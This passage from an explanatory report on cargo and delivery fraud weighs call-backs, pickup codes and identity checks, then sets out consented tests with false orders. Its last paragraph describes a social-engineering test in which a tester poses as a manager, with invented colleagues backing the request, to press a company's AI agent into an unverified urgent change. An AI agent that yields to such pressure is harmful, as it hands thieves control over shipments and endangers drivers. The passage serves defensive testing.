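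Calling a dispatcher back to check their identity works less well when a thief controls the number being called. The FBI reports that thieves have changed trucking companies' contact details in the official federal register, so a broker who looks up the number there could reach the thief. Verisk CargoNet reports that criminals have also broken into companies' internet-based phone systems, which it considers more dangerous than ordinary spoofing. A number the driver wrote down last year is safer than one looked up today, but it does not help if the thief controls the company's phone line.

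Companies have not published measurements of how many thefts call-backs prevent. It is still possible to work out when a call would be worth making. Let q be the chance that a request is false, e the chance that the call exposes it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the call. The call pays for itself when

q × e × L > c

CargoNet's average loss per theft in 2025 was $273,990. If a call costs $5 in staff time and exposes half of all false requests, it pays for itself when at least one request in about 27,400 is false. For a $40 meal, at least one request in four would have to be false. Freight companies should therefore call back routinely when a destination changes, while delivery companies would lose money by doing so. This calculation counts only the value of the goods, though, and leaves out harm to drivers, such as the death of the driver who went to collect the package in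 Ohio.

Call-backs could also overwhelm a delivery company. In a city with 40 orders a minute, if 2% of orders changed after acceptance and each change led to a three-minute call, staff would spend 57.6 hours a day on the phone. The company would be tempted to let its AI agent answer the calls. If it did, couriers would lose their independent check.

### Codes and identity checks

A pickup code shows that the person collecting a load has information the broker or shipper gave out. This helps a warehouse turn away a stranger who knows only the name of a trucking company. But a thief using the real company's account gets the code along with the job. A code also can't protect a load after it leaves the warehouse, and Verisk CargoNet warns about thieves changing the delivery address at that stage. A second code at delivery might help if the sender gave it directly to the intended recipient.

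A code would probably not have saved Toland-Hall. The scammers had placed the order, so they could have read Brock the code over the phone. Delivery codes would not have stopped the DoorDash fraud either, because the group controlled the customer accounts too.

Identity checks could make false accounts harder to obtain. If every new customer had to prove who they were, an agent that can invent a dozen names in a minute would need a real or stolen document for each one. Honest customers would also have to show identification before ordering dinner, and some of them would order elsewhere. A company could limit the inconvenience by asking for identification only when a new customer requests a pickup from somebody else's home.

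The best evidence on identity checks comes from freight, and it is mixed. Verisk CargoNet says the industry's anti-fraud tools have worked, but criminals have responded by stealing real companies' credentials or buying trucking companies. Verisk earns money from fraud prevention, so it has a reason to praise these tools and to warn that customers need more of them. Its figures are consistent with criminals switching methods. In the second quarter of 2026, fraud through recently bought companies fell significantly, while schemes using compromised email or misdirected shipments stayed fairly steady.

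Companies also have to identify their own workers. 404 Media's *Men Stole Over $1 Million from DoorDash Delivery Drivers* reports charges against two men accused of impersonating couriers in contacts with customer service and diverting the couriers' wages. If support staff can mistake a thief for a courier, an impersonator might also take over a courier's account and accept jobs under a trusted name. Requiring confirmation from the courier's existing phone before any account change would make this harder.

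### Sending false orders on purpose

An assessor can test all of this with the company's consent, using safe addresses where test team members are waiting. For the direct route, a caller could ask 30 drivers to take a parcel to a new address. Half of the calls should use a clone of a real dispatcher's voice, with the dispatcher's permission, and the rest an unfamiliar human voice. If drivers obey both voices equally often, training them to listen for clones would be a waste of time. Even if all 30 refuse, the true rate of obedience could be almost 10%, so the assessor shouldn't declare the problem solved.

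To simulate a stolen login, the assessor could use a dispatcher's account at an unusual hour to reassign a few harmless jobs by hand, and record how long it takes before anybody asks why. The assessor should also try the logins of people who have left the company. To simulate false customers, the assessor could send a test copy of the system a burst of orders from new accounts to one street, then a single pickup from the home of somebody who has never used the app. The software may well accept the single pickup even if it catches the burst.

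If the company uses an AI agent, a tester should write to it posing as a manager and request an urgent change without giving proof of identity. The tester should then repeat the request with two more invented colleagues supporting it, because an agent that refuses one stranger may comply when others back the request.
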